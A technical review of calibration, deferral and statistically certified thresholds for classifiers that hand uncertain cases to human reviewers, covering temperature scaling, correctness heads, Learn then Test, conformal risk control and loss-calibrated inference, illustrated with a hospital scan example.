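| Small CNN | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
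| WideResNet-50 | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

For the small CNN, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but about 1% of the gap. The ensemble was less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled network, but its gap was 24% smaller, so choosing between the two by calibration error would have meant picking the worse system for deferral.

The ensemble's advantage in the table may not come from better ordering alone. Averaging five networks changes some of the answers as well as the confidences, and a more accurate classifier tends to have a smaller gap. Replacing the small CNN with a ResNet-18 reduced the gap from 0.086 to 0.033, far more than any change of score did. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that self-adaptive training and similar methods affect both accuracy and ranking.

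### Why temperature scaling barely changes the order

A classifier computes a raw score $z_j$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by the same number $T$ first:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 makes every prediction less confident. This temperature acts on the outputs of a trained model, unlike the temperature that widens or narrows a posterior.

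With two labels, the confidence depends only on the difference between the two raw scores. A case with a larger difference is more confident at every temperature, so the order never changes. With three or more labels, the confidence also depends on how the losing labels share the rest of the probability, and two cases can swap places. Rabanser and Papernot give an example:

| Case | Raw scores | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
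|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 57.6% | 41.1% |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 51.2% | 42.8% |

Case A has two moderately weak alternatives to its top label, and both gain a lot of probability when the temperature rises. Case B's main alternative is already almost as probable as its top label and can gain little, so B loses less confidence. Above a temperature of about 1.7, B has higher confidence than A.

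Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps are very rare because they need finely tuned raw scores. That is true of swaps at one exact temperature, but raising the temperature from 1 to 3 swaps every pair of cases that crosses anywhere in between, and the argument doesn't show that such pairs are rare. The measurements are better evidence. On CIFAR-100 the gap changed by at most 0.001, once in the wrong direction, and the earlier studies that Rabanser and Papernot cite found only small improvements.

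Vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling adjust the raw scores of different labels differently, so they can reorder many cases, but the new order isn't necessarily better. Rabanser's thesis recommended both methods in August 2025 as ways to close the gap. By October, Rabanser and Papernot were warning against them, citing experiments in which both methods consistently made the ordering worse.

### Learned correctness heads

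A correctness head is a small network that uses the classifier's internal features to predict whether the answer is wrong. Because it uses more than the confidence, it could separate the two halves of the 1,000 cases if their features differ.

Rabanser and Papernot trained such heads on 512 features from a ResNet-18, using a fifth of the training data, which they had withheld from the classifier. They measured a head's advantage as the reduction in mean squared error compared with the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the advantage grew substantially during training for raw and temperature-scaled confidence, but hardly at all for self-adaptive training or ensembles. On CIFAR-10, it stayed close to its starting value for every method. On photographs of car models, it grew for every method except the ensemble.

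They conclude that a classifier's ranking is close to ideal when the head can't improve on it. But the plots show the change in advantage since the first round of training, so a flat line doesn't mean the advantage is zero. A small head can also miss a pattern that a better one would find.

The link between the advantage and the ranking is sound in principle. The best possible head would output every case's true error, and its advantage would equal the mean squared difference between that error and the original score. A score can only misorder cases to the extent that it misstates their errors, which leads to

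$$\text{ranking error at coverage } c \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{\text{advantage of the best head}}}{c}$$

Rabanser and Papernot state a similar bound without dividing by $c$, but their proof requires the division, which makes a large difference at low coverage.

A small reduction in mean squared error can accompany a large reduction in deferral loss. In the example of 1,000 cases, the recalibrated score of 4% has a mean squared error of 0.0384, which the best head would reduce by 0.0016, or about 4%. The same head would cut the deferral loss from 40 to 25, or by 38%. Developers should therefore judge a head by its deferral loss.

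### Probabilities that are good enough for a decision

A wrong probability does no harm to a decision if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true one. For one fixed decision, Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, therefore define the loss from miscalibration as the improvement that would come from replacing each prediction with the observed frequency. Applied to deferral, with $e$ as the true error rate of the cases that share the prediction $\hat e$, the definition gives

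$$L(r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|e - r| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{r \text{ lies between } \hat e \text{ and } e\}\,\right]$$

In the batch of scans, only the older machine contributes to this loss, and only when the deferral cost is between 2% and 8%:

| Deferral cost | Loss with the original predictions | Loss with the observed rates | Loss from miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 2.5% | 28.5 | 17.5 | 11 |
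| 5% | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| 7% | 34 | 32 | 2 |
| 10% | 37 | 37 | 0 |

The calibration decision loss is the worst case over all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. If ECE is the usual calibration error, then Hu and Wu prove that

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \le \text{calibration decision loss} \le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}$$

The upper limit is tighter for deferral alone. When $r$ lies between $\hat e$ and $e$, the distance from $e$ to $r$ can't exceed the distance from $e$ to $\hat e$, so the loss is never more than the ECE. The scans have an ECE of 1.2 percentage points, which caps the loss at 12 per 1,000 scans. A small calibration error therefore guarantees that the gain from recalibration is small, but it doesn't limit the gain from better information. After recalibration, the example of 1,000 cases has a calibration decision loss of zero, although a better-informed layer could still save 15 of the 40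 units.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start from the users and ask what kind of calibration they need. Given a set of loss functions, they call predictions $\hat p$ decision-calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\right]$$

for every loss $\ell$ in the set and every rule $\delta$ that is the standard rule for some loss in the set. Here $Y$ is the real outcome and $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities. A user can compute the left side without any labels, and the right side is what the user will actually pay.

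Decision calibration guarantees such a user that the predicted loss is correct on average and that no rule designed for another loss in the set would have done better. For deferral, the set contains one loss for every possible deferral cost, and the rules are Chow's rule at different thresholds. Zhao and colleagues prove that predictions are decision-calibrated for all deferral costs from 0 to 1 if and only if their confidence is calibrated in the ordinary sense.

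That equivalence depends on all errors having the same loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed cancer, 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.12 for a deferral. Among scans with 90% confidence, the answer "benign" might be right 84% of the time and "malignant" 96% of the time. If the two answers are equally common, 90% of them are right overall, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. But answering "benign" has a true expected loss of 0.16, not the predicted 0.10, so the system answers when it should defer.

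Calibrating the entire vector of probabilities would solve this for every possible loss, but the number of labelled cases needed can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm that works for all users who choose among a limited number of actions, and the number of cases it needs grows only polynomially with the number of classes. On images of skin lesions and on the ImageNet photo collection, it led to better decisions and more accurate loss estimates than existing recalibration methods. Its guarantees hold only on average over the population and only for rules that use the predicted probabilities, so they don't help to separate cases with identical predictions.

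### Measuring the loss from a sample

In general, nobody can estimate the calibration decision loss reliably from a finite sample. If every case has a different predicted error, a correction chosen in hindsight can map each prediction to its outcome. Suppose 1,000 cases have slightly different predicted errors around 3%, all of them accurate, and 30 answers turn out wrong. If each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and each deferral adds 0.05, a hindsight correction would defer exactly those 30 cases and reduce the loss from 30 to 1.5. The estimated avoidable loss would be 28.5, although the true value is zero because the predictions were already accurate.

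More data doesn't help, because new cases bring new distinct predictions. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that a perfectly calibrated predictor can have a measured loss of at least 1/9 at any sample size. They conclude that no measure can both put an upper bound on the loss of every user who takes the predictions at face value and shrink to zero on samples from calibrated predictors.

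One way around this is to consider only simple corrections. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of cases required depends on how complicated a set of cases the corrections can place above a cutoff. An increasing map can split the scores at only one point, so its loss is easy to estimate. No finite number of cases is enough for smooth maps, because a smooth curve can cross a cutoff any number of times in tiny ripples and so pick out almost any set of cases.

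Gopalan and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, isotonic regression produces a single corrected score that does about as well on every loss function as the best increasing map for that loss. A hospital that uses it can therefore recalibrate before choosing the deferral cost.

Because the measure considers only increasing maps, it does not capture errors in the order of the predictions. For the scans at a deferral cost of 5%, the best increasing map saves 2 units, while replacing each prediction with its observed error rate saves 6. Gopalan and colleagues allow an intermediate class of maps, in which the predictions mapped above any cutoff may form a few separate intervals. Two intervals are enough for the scans, since the layer has to defer at predicted errors of 2% and 30% and act at 1% and 3%.

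Bairaktari and colleagues object that restricting the corrections relies on assumptions about the predictor that are hard to verify. They allow all possible corrections but have people round each prediction before acting on it. Cases whose predictions fall in the same bin then get the same decision, so a correction chosen in hindsight can't treat them separately. Their new measure, which uses soft-edged bins, has a nearly optimal estimation error.

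Rounding can hide the small differences in predicted error that matter for deferral. In the simplest binned version, the best number of bins is roughly the cube root of the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, that means about 10 bins, each 10 percentage points wide. Clear scans, ordinary scans and scans from the older machine would all fall into the same bin, with their predicted error rounded to 0%, so the system would accept them all. Bins 1 point wide would need about a million cases. A hospital could use narrower bins near its deferral cost, but would lose the guarantee for users with very different costs.

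A forecaster that learns the outcome after every prediction can also correct itself as it goes. Hu and Wu give a randomised algorithm whose calibration decision loss after $T$ predictions is at most about $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. No algorithm can reduce the ECE that fast. But the method needs the outcome of every case, and a hospital may never learn the outcomes of scans that no radiologist reviewed.

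### One deferral cost or several

For a single fixed deferral cost, the system makes the right decision at each value of the score if the predicted and true error rates are on the same side of that cost. Matching the total predicted loss to the actual loss doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the deferral cost is 5%, and 500 cases have a predicted error of 3% and a true error of 7%, while another 500 have a predicted error of 4.5% and a true error of 0.5%. The predicted and true errors both average 3.75%, so the system accepts all 1,000 cases and predicts its total loss correctly, but it should have deferred the first 500.

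The hospital can also compare a few candidate rules on held-out data without using a general calibration measure. For each rule, it can count 1 for each error and 0.05 for each deferral, then compare the totals.

If the deferral cost may change within a known range, the predicted and true error rates must be on the same side of every cost in that range. Predicting a 1% error rate when the true rate is 3% does no harm if the cost will always be between 4% and 10%. If the cost could be anything, the confidence has to be calibrated at every level, as Zhao and colleagues proved.

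A layer that returns only "act" or "defer" can become outdated as soon as the cost of deferring changes. For example, a layer trained on the scans at a cost of 5% defers the older machine's scans. If reviewers become scarce and the cost rises to 10%, keeping those decisions gives a loss of 41, while acting on the older machine's scans would reduce it to 37.

The layer described earlier, trained on Mao and colleagues' smooth loss, avoids this if it fits well and has no penalty pulling it towards an anchor. Its score is $s = \log(r/e)$, so changing the cost from $r$ to $r'$ only requires adding $\log(r'/r)$. Raising the cost from 5% to 10% adds 0.69, which moves the score for the older machine's scans from −0.47 to 0.22, and the system starts to accept them without retraining. If the developers had kept only the layer's decisions and not its scores, they would have to retrain it.

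## Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Recalibrating a model or training a decision layer does not guarantee that the error rate among accepted scans will stay under a stated limit. A hospital can get a statistical guarantee from held-out data by counting the wrong answers among the scans a threshold would accept and calculating how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The calculation is valid however the scores were produced, even if the posterior is wrong, as long as new scans resemble the held-out ones.

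A poor score then reduces coverage, but the error limit still holds. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, make this point about prediction sets, which list several possible answers. If the scores are random, the guarantee still holds but the sets are useless. If the deferral score were random, the error rate on the scans would be 5.7% at every threshold. No threshold would meet a 2% limit, so the system would defer every scan.

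### One threshold, chosen in advance

Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold before it looks at any held-out labels. The number of errors among the $n$ held-out scans that the threshold accepts then follows a binomial distribution. If the hospital finds $k$ errors and the limit is $\alpha$, it computes how likely so few errors would be if the true rate were exactly at the limit:

$$p = \Pr\left(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le k\right)$$

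The threshold passes if this p-value is at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 5%, a threshold with a true error rate above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

With no errors, the p-value is $(1-\alpha)^n$. For a 1% limit, $0.99^n$ has to fall to 0.05, which takes 299 accepted scans. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. At 50% coverage, the hospital has to label about twice as many scans, because only half are accepted. One error raises the requirement for the 1% limit to 473, and two errors raise it to 628.

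A safe threshold can also fail the test by chance. If the true error rate is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance that 299 accepted scans contain no errors. If the true error rate is 1% and the limit is 2%, the threshold has a 44% chance of passing with 500 accepted scans, 79% with 1,000 and 98% with 2,000.

### Testing many thresholds

The hospital usually doesn't know in advance which threshold to use. If it tests a hundred and keeps whichever passes, every unsafe one gets its own chance to pass by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a problem of multiple testing. For deferral, their procedure has four steps:

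1. List the candidate thresholds without looking at the held-out labels.
2. For each candidate, count the errors among the held-out cases it accepts and compute the p-value.
3. Decide which candidates pass, with a correction for the number of tests.
4. Use the least cautious candidate that passes.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing usually loses less coverage. It tests the thresholds one at a time, starting with the most cautious, each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. A badly chosen order can stop the search too early, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

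The guarantee covers all the passing thresholds at once, so a hospital can choose among them by any criterion. It could pick the one with the lowest total loss from errors and deferrals, which combines Chow's rule with a hard limit on errors.

Suppose the hospital has 5,000 held-out scans in the usual proportions, with exactly the expected number of errors, and wants 95% confidence in a 2% limit. The table compares the true ranking with the posterior's ranking, which puts the older machine's scans ahead of the ordinary ones.

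| Ranking | Kinds of scan accepted | Accepted scans | Errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Clear | 2,500 | 25 | below 0.001 |
| True | Clear, ordinary | 3,500 | 55 | 0.04 |
| True | Clear, ordinary, older machine | 4,500 | 135 | above 0.99 |
| Posterior's | Clear | 2,500 | 25 | below 0.001 |
| Posterior's | Clear, older machine | 3,500 | 105 | above 0.99 |

Fixed-sequence testing certifies 70% coverage with the true ranking and 50% with the posterior's. The limit holds in both cases, but the posterior's worse ranking lowers coverage by 20 points. Bonferroni's correction for four candidates would require a p-value of at most 0.0125, and the true ranking would then also get only 50% coverage. Even with fixed-sequence testing, the 70% result is somewhat lucky, because the second row would pass on about 59% of samples of this size.

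Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the method on ImageNet with an existing classifier. They set a 15% limit with 90% confidence and tested 1,001 thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. In each of 100 random splits, they used 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 45,000 to measure the resulting error rate.

With that many candidates, the choice of correction matters. If a threshold accepts 4,000 of the 5,000 images, a 15% error rate would produce 600 errors on average. Fixed-sequence testing passes the threshold with up to about 570 errors, while Bonferroni's correction allows only about 515. Across their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-sequence testing had much more power.

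They also dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 images. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the number accepted depends on the scores and not on the labels. A stricter error limit needs a higher minimum. At a 1% limit and 95% confidence, a threshold that accepts fewer than 299 cases can't pass even with no errors, so a sequence of tests that started there would stop immediately.

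### Which error rate, and how often the limit holds

Some methods limit a different error rate, the share of all cases that the system both accepts and gets wrong. This rate equals the error rate on accepted cases multiplied by coverage, so it can be small when coverage is low, even if many of the accepted cases are wrong.

Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, limits this second rate for AI assistants that answer routine requests from stored responses and pass the rest to a language model. On one dataset with a 10% limit, fixed-sequence testing gave 94.0% coverage, while correcting the bound for every candidate threshold gave 73.8%. At 94.0% coverage, at most 10.6% of accepted answers can be wrong, so the two error rates are nearly equal. On a smaller dataset, a method that borrowed information from a larger one reached 18.5% coverage under the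 same limit, which would allow up to 54% of accepted answers to be wrong. The error rate among accepted cases is the one that matters for patients whose scans no radiologist will see.

Guarantees also differ in how often they hold. *Learn then Test* gives a high-probability guarantee that the chosen threshold keeps the error rate within the limit for at least 95% of the held-out sets the hospital might have drawn. An average guarantee bounds only the mean error rate over those sets. If half of all hospitals had an accepted-case error rate of 1% and the other half had 3%, at equal coverage, the average would meet a 2% limit even though half of the hospitals exceeded it.

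Even with a fairly large held-out set, the result depends on which cases happen to be in it. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that prediction sets calibrated on 1,000 held-out cases to contain the right answer 90% of the time will actually contain it between 88% and 92% of the time. A hospital normally calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold, so a guarantee that holds with high probability for that calibration suits a safeguard better than one that holds on average across many.

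### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control provides a guarantee on average. It uses a loss between 0 and 1 for each case and chooses the least cautious threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}_i + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 stands for the next case, which the rule assumes has the worst possible loss. The theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also requires the loss to be monotone, so a stricter threshold must never increase the loss on any case.

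The share of cases that are both accepted and wrong meets this condition, because deferring a case can remove an error but never add one. With 1,000 held-out scans and a 2% limit, the rule allows 19 accepted errors, since 20/1,001 is just under 2%. The binomial test at 95% confidence would allow only 12.

The accepted-case error rate doesn't meet the condition. It is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

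$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{accepted and wrong}\} - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{accepted}\}\right] \le 0$$

A wrong accepted answer adds $1-\alpha$ to the total, a right one adds $-\alpha$, and a deferral adds 0. Deferring a right answer under a stricter threshold therefore raises the total. If the posterior had ranked the older machine's scans as the safest, the strictest threshold would have accepted only those scans, with an 8% error rate. Loosening the threshold to include the clear scans would have cut the rate to 3%.

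*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the rule can miss its target by an arbitrary amount if the loss is not monotone. One workaround is to replace each loss with a monotone version, but this helps only if the original loss was nearly monotone.

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presented a proof that a similar rule controls the accepted-case error rate on average. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) later gave an exact counterexample. With 25 held-out cases and a 20% limit, the rule's error rate is 20.8%. This is only slightly over the limit, but it makes the claimed guarantee false.

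*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, which measures how much the results change when one case is removed from the held-out set. An unstable rule needs a larger safety margin. On ImageNet, with 1,000 held-out images and a 10% limit, the estimated margin was 0.006. Adding it moved the error rate on accepted cases from slightly above 10% to slightly below. *Learn then Test* was much more conservative, and its results varied more.

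This margin comes from resampling the held-out data. Angelopoulos does not prove that the estimate is reliable, leaving that to future work. Low coverage also magnifies any excess. Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that an excess in the expectation above must be divided by coverage to give the excess in the error rate on accepted cases, so at 20% coverage an excess of 0.006 becomes 3 percentage points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that for a finite list of thresholds the excess grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as held-out data accumulate. It also proves that no analysis can remove the excess in general.

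Wang, Ye and colleagues' fix starts from a threshold certified on separate data and loosens it within a range they can prove is safe. In their question-answering experiments, *Learn then Test* gave higher coverage in 51 of 60 comparisons. So for accepted-case error, the provable average guarantee was weaker than that of *Learn then Test* and usually didn't increase coverage.

### Keeping the data apart

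All these guarantees assume the score was fixed before anyone used the held-out labels. A hospital with a decision layer therefore needs three sets of labelled scans, none of which it used to fit the posterior.

| Data | Purpose | What reuse breaks |
|---|---|---|
| For the layer | Train the layer and list candidate thresholds | Reusing these scans to certify a threshold hides the layer's overfitting |
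| For the threshold | Run the tests, once | Trying new layers on these scans until one passes raises the chance of a false pass |
| For testing | Measure the final error rate and coverage | Changing the system after seeing the result makes the measurement too optimistic |

The first kind of reuse can make the guarantee badly wrong. Suppose a flexible layer trains on 1,000 scans, 57 of which the model gets wrong, and memorises those 57. On the same scans, it accepts the other 943 without an error, which appears to certify an error rate of at most 0.32%. But if the layer learned nothing that helps on new scans, the error rate among those it accepts is still 5.7%.

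The second kind of mistake is easier to make without noticing. If a team tries 20 unsafe layers and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Tests on the same scans aren't independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Skipping the test is worse, since a threshold that only just meets the limit on validation data can easily exceed it on test data.

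Using separate data to set the threshold also makes it possible to certify any decision layer, however complicated. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves this for a score that combines several others. This works because the combination is fixed once training is over, and the threshold data weren't used to train it. A valid certificate doesn't make the combination useful, though. In Kotte's experiments, the combination ranked cases only marginally better and didn't increase the number of systems that passed.

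### Choosing the score and the threshold together

A hospital can compare several layers on the threshold data if it counts every combination of layer and threshold as a candidate. With three layers, it can run one fixed sequence for each at a third of the usual $\delta$. For a 1% limit with no errors, the number of accepted scans required then rises from 299 to 408.

The candidates can include policies other than thresholds on one score, such as the layer's odd-looking policy of accepting scans with predicted errors of 1% and 3% while deferring those with 2% and 30%. On the 5,000 scans, this policy accepts the clear and ordinary ones, makes 55 errors, and gets the p-value of 0.04 in the table. If the hospital tests it immediately after the policy that accepts only clear scans, it passes, and coverage rises from 50% to 70%. The layer recovers the coverage lost to the bad ranking, and the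 hospital still uses the held-out labels to enforce the error limit.

Some systems must choose two settings together, such as how many labels to include in an answer and when to defer. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify pairs of settings from a fixed list. At a single stated confidence level, their method puts an upper limit on the loss on accepted cases and lower limits on coverage and utility, where utility is the value of accepted answers minus a penalty for deferrals. The coverage limit prevents a system from meeting its error limit by deferring almost everything. If no pair qualifies, the algorithm returns "infeasible".

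Low coverage is difficult because it leaves few accepted cases to learn from. Yu and Liu use a bound that gets tighter when the losses vary little. On one image-segmentation dataset, it certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than a simpler bound did. On another, the simpler bound did better.

### When no threshold can pass

Sometimes a limit is out of reach because the model makes too many mistakes. Kotte derives the minimum amount of deferral from the overall error rate $\mu$. If coverage is $c$, the accepted cases contribute at most $c\alpha$ to the overall rate and the deferred cases contribute at most $1-c$, so $\mu \le c\alpha + (1-c)$. Rearranging gives

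$$\text{share deferred} = 1 - c \;\ge\; \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

The system's overall error rate on the scans is 5.7%, so meeting the 2% limit requires deferring at least 3.8% of them. Deferring that few is possible only if every deferred answer is wrong. Even if the scans were ranked by their true error rates, the system would have to defer 25% of them.

The minimum deferral rate can be high for language models. Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on extracting names, answering questions, classifying text and filling in structured records. On one set of factual questions, five of the models were wrong 80.4% of the time on average, so they would have to defer at least 78.2% of the questions to meet a 10% limit. The average loss for filling in records was only 3.3%, so the formula requires no deferral for that task.

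Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, with limits of 20% or less, the best of three statistical bounds certified 80 combinations, compared with 51 for the standard bound. Most combinations failed with every bound.

The formula is simple arithmetic, as Kotte acknowledges, and it applies to any deferral method. It is still a useful first check, because with a few hundred labels a team can find out that a limit cannot be met before building a decision layer. A more accurate model directly lowers the minimum.

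### Bayesian predictions as scores

Bayesian conformal methods combine the two approaches by using the posterior to compute a score and held-out labels to provide the guarantee. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, use the predictive distribution to score how plausible each possible outcome is. The prediction set contains every outcome whose score reaches a cutoff. The "split" version fits the posterior to one part of the data and uses the rest to set the cutoff. The "full" version uses all the data for both steps, but it has to recompute the posterior for every candidate outcome. Both versions have valid coverage on average whatever the model and prior, though a better model can make the sets smaller.

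In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026) tested a split version on medical records from 442 people with diabetes. They deliberately chose a bad prior and aimed for 80% interval coverage. The ordinary Bayesian intervals contained the true outcome only 49.2% of the time. Calibrating on held-out data raised coverage to 80.0% but made the intervals nearly twice as wide.

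In this experiment, a standard conformal method without a Bayesian score did about as well, with 78.8% interval coverage and slightly narrower intervals. Wu and colleagues also aimed for at least 80% interval coverage in at least four out of five calibrations, but an average of 80.0% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points suggests that roughly half of the 50 runs fell short, although some of that spread is noise from small test sets. The Bayesian score was more useful on artificial data with two separate clusters of likely outcomes. The prediction sets could then leave out the gap between the clusters, and their average size fell from 4.82 to 2.07.

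Deferral requires a limit on the error rate among accepted cases, which a prediction set doesn't directly provide. Suppose a hospital builds sets that contain the right label for 98% of scans, and the system acts whenever the set has only one label, which happens for half of the scans. All the misses could fall in that half, so the accepted-case error rate could be as high as 4%. It is simpler to use the predicted error from the posterior as the score in *Learn then Test*, which limits the accepted-case error rate itself.

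### Single cases, small groups and changed inputs

A certified 2% limit doesn't mean that any particular accepted scan has a 2% chance of being wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions. They give the example of prediction sets that meet a 90% target exactly because they always contain the right answer for 90% of the population and never contain it for the other 10%.

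Small groups have the same problem. With a 4% limit, the hospital could certify a threshold that accepts the older machine's scans despite their 8% error rate. The hospital can calibrate each group separately, but then each group needs enough labels of its own. To be 95% confident that ten groups all meet a 1% limit, the hospital needs 528 accepted scans from each group, with no errors among them. A clinic with 150 accepted scans a year would take three and a half years to collect them.

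The guarantee also lapses when the inputs change. Suppose the hospital certifies the 4% limit, and then the number of scans from the older machine rises from 200 to 500 per batch, with the other numbers unchanged. The accepted-case error rate then rises from 3% to 4.25%. Kotte tested thresholds on datasets other than the ones they were set on. In 16 of these transfers, the model's overall error rate on the new dataset was above the limit, and the accepted-case error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of them. Reweighting the held-out cases can correct for some known changes. The binomial test also assumes independent cases, so it can't be applied directly to robots and AI agents whose earlier actions affect their later inputs.

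## Improving the posterior instead

A decision layer can learn to defer the older machine's scans even though the posterior still predicts a 2% error for them. The alternative is to improve the posterior until Chow's rule defers those scans without a trained layer. Some methods build the loss from each decision into the inference, some widen the posterior after testing it on simulated data, and others start from a better approximation. Starting from a better approximation has so far achieved much more than building in the loss, which has achieved little. In the one direct comparison, a better approximation performed almost as well as a trained layer.

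### Building the cost into the inference

Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani proposed loss-calibrated inference in 2011. Because an approximation can't be accurate everywhere, the method aims to make it accurate where the decision depends on it. For example, a model that uses a temperature sensor to prevent engine failure needs to be accurate near the critical temperature but can be rough elsewhere.

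Let $U(\theta, c)$ be the expected utility of decision $c$ if $\theta$ were the true parameter setting. For deferring, this is $1 - r$ under every setting. For acting, it is the probability under $\theta$ that the answer is right. The expected utility under the exact posterior is too hard to compute, so the method maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[U(\theta, c)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log U(\theta, c)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

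The KL term alone would give ordinary variational inference. The utility term favours a $q$ that puts more weight on settings under which the decision has high utility. The algorithm alternates between improving $q$ for the current decisions and choosing the best decisions for the current $q$.

The utility term can make a system act when it should defer. In the model with two settings, A and B have posterior weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The answer "benign" has a 90% chance of being right under A and 50% under B, so the predicted error is 20%. With a deferral cost of 18%, the exact posterior leads to deferral. But if the current decision is to act, the best $q$ multiplies each weight by the chance of being right and rescales, which gives A 84% and B 16% and lowers the predicted error to 16%. An algorithm that starts by acting therefore never switches to deferring. It defers only if it starts by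 deferring, so the result depends on the starting point, as it did for Vadera and colleagues' correction.

As Kuśmierczyk and colleagues point out, the utility term doesn't depend on the observed outcomes. Labels affect the result only through the likelihood, as in ordinary inference. If the exact posterior also predicts an error of 2% for the older machine's scans, no term in the objective raises that prediction.

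### Small gains from knowing the cost

Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with Monte Carlo dropout by adding the utility to the usual training objective as an extra penalty. When they gave pedestrians and cars a high utility in a network that labels street scenes, it labelled both more accurately without labelling the background less accurately. Giving important classes more weight in the training loss is simpler, but can overfit badly when labels are noisy. Cobb and colleagues explain that such weights change the model's assumptions about noise, whereas a utility describes only the consequences of a mistake.

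Kuśmierczyk and colleagues adapted the method to continuous decisions. On a small model of treatment effects in eight schools, it reduced the loss on the training data by 1%. The approximation moved towards the region where the exact posterior has more probability, but its variances shrank slightly. Better decisions can therefore come with an even narrower posterior. On the last.fm data, the method's gain was much smaller than the trained layer's.

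*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) also changes the kind of approximation. Expectation propagation builds the approximate posterior $q$ from one simple factor per data point and penalises it for leaving out plausible settings. The paper adds the utility as one more factor. In its demonstration, an operator has a few noisy temperature readings from a nuclear reactor and must decide whether to shut it down. The exact posterior has a small second peak above the meltdown temperature. Variational inference missed this peak, with or without the utility, as did standard expectation propagation, and only loss-calibrated expectation propagation led to the decision to shut the reactor down.

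The larger test was less encouraging. Morais and Pillow simulated classification problems with 15 training points each and scored the decisions from 0 (as good as the exact posterior's) to 1 (the opposite decision every time). In the setting most like deferral, where a false alarm has a loss of 0.05 and a miss has a loss of 1, variational inference scored 0.085 with and without loss calibration. Expectation propagation scored 0.0018 with loss calibration and 0.0014 without. No difference between a standard method and its loss-calibrated version was statistically significant in any setting, so the choice of approximation mattered far more than loss calibration.

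*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) suggests that such gains are small partly because changing a decision helps only in proportion to how far the true probability is from the threshold. With a deferral cost of 0.05, deferring a case whose true probability of error is 0.06 saves only 0.01. A loss-calibrated posterior stays close to the ordinary one, so the decisions it changes are probably mostly near the threshold, where each change gains little if the predictions are roughly right.

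Plummer measures the smallest KL divergence from an approximation that would reverse its decision. With a deferral cost of 5%, this distance is 0.041 for the clear scans, 0.016 for the older machine's scans and 0.006 for the ordinary scans. The correct decision to accept the ordinary scans is therefore easier to reverse than the wrong decision to accept the older machine's. The distance shows how fragile a decision is, but finding out whether the decision is wrong requires the exact posterior or real outcomes. Plummer also shows that a restricted family of approximations may not contain the distributions that would change the decision, whatever objective is used.

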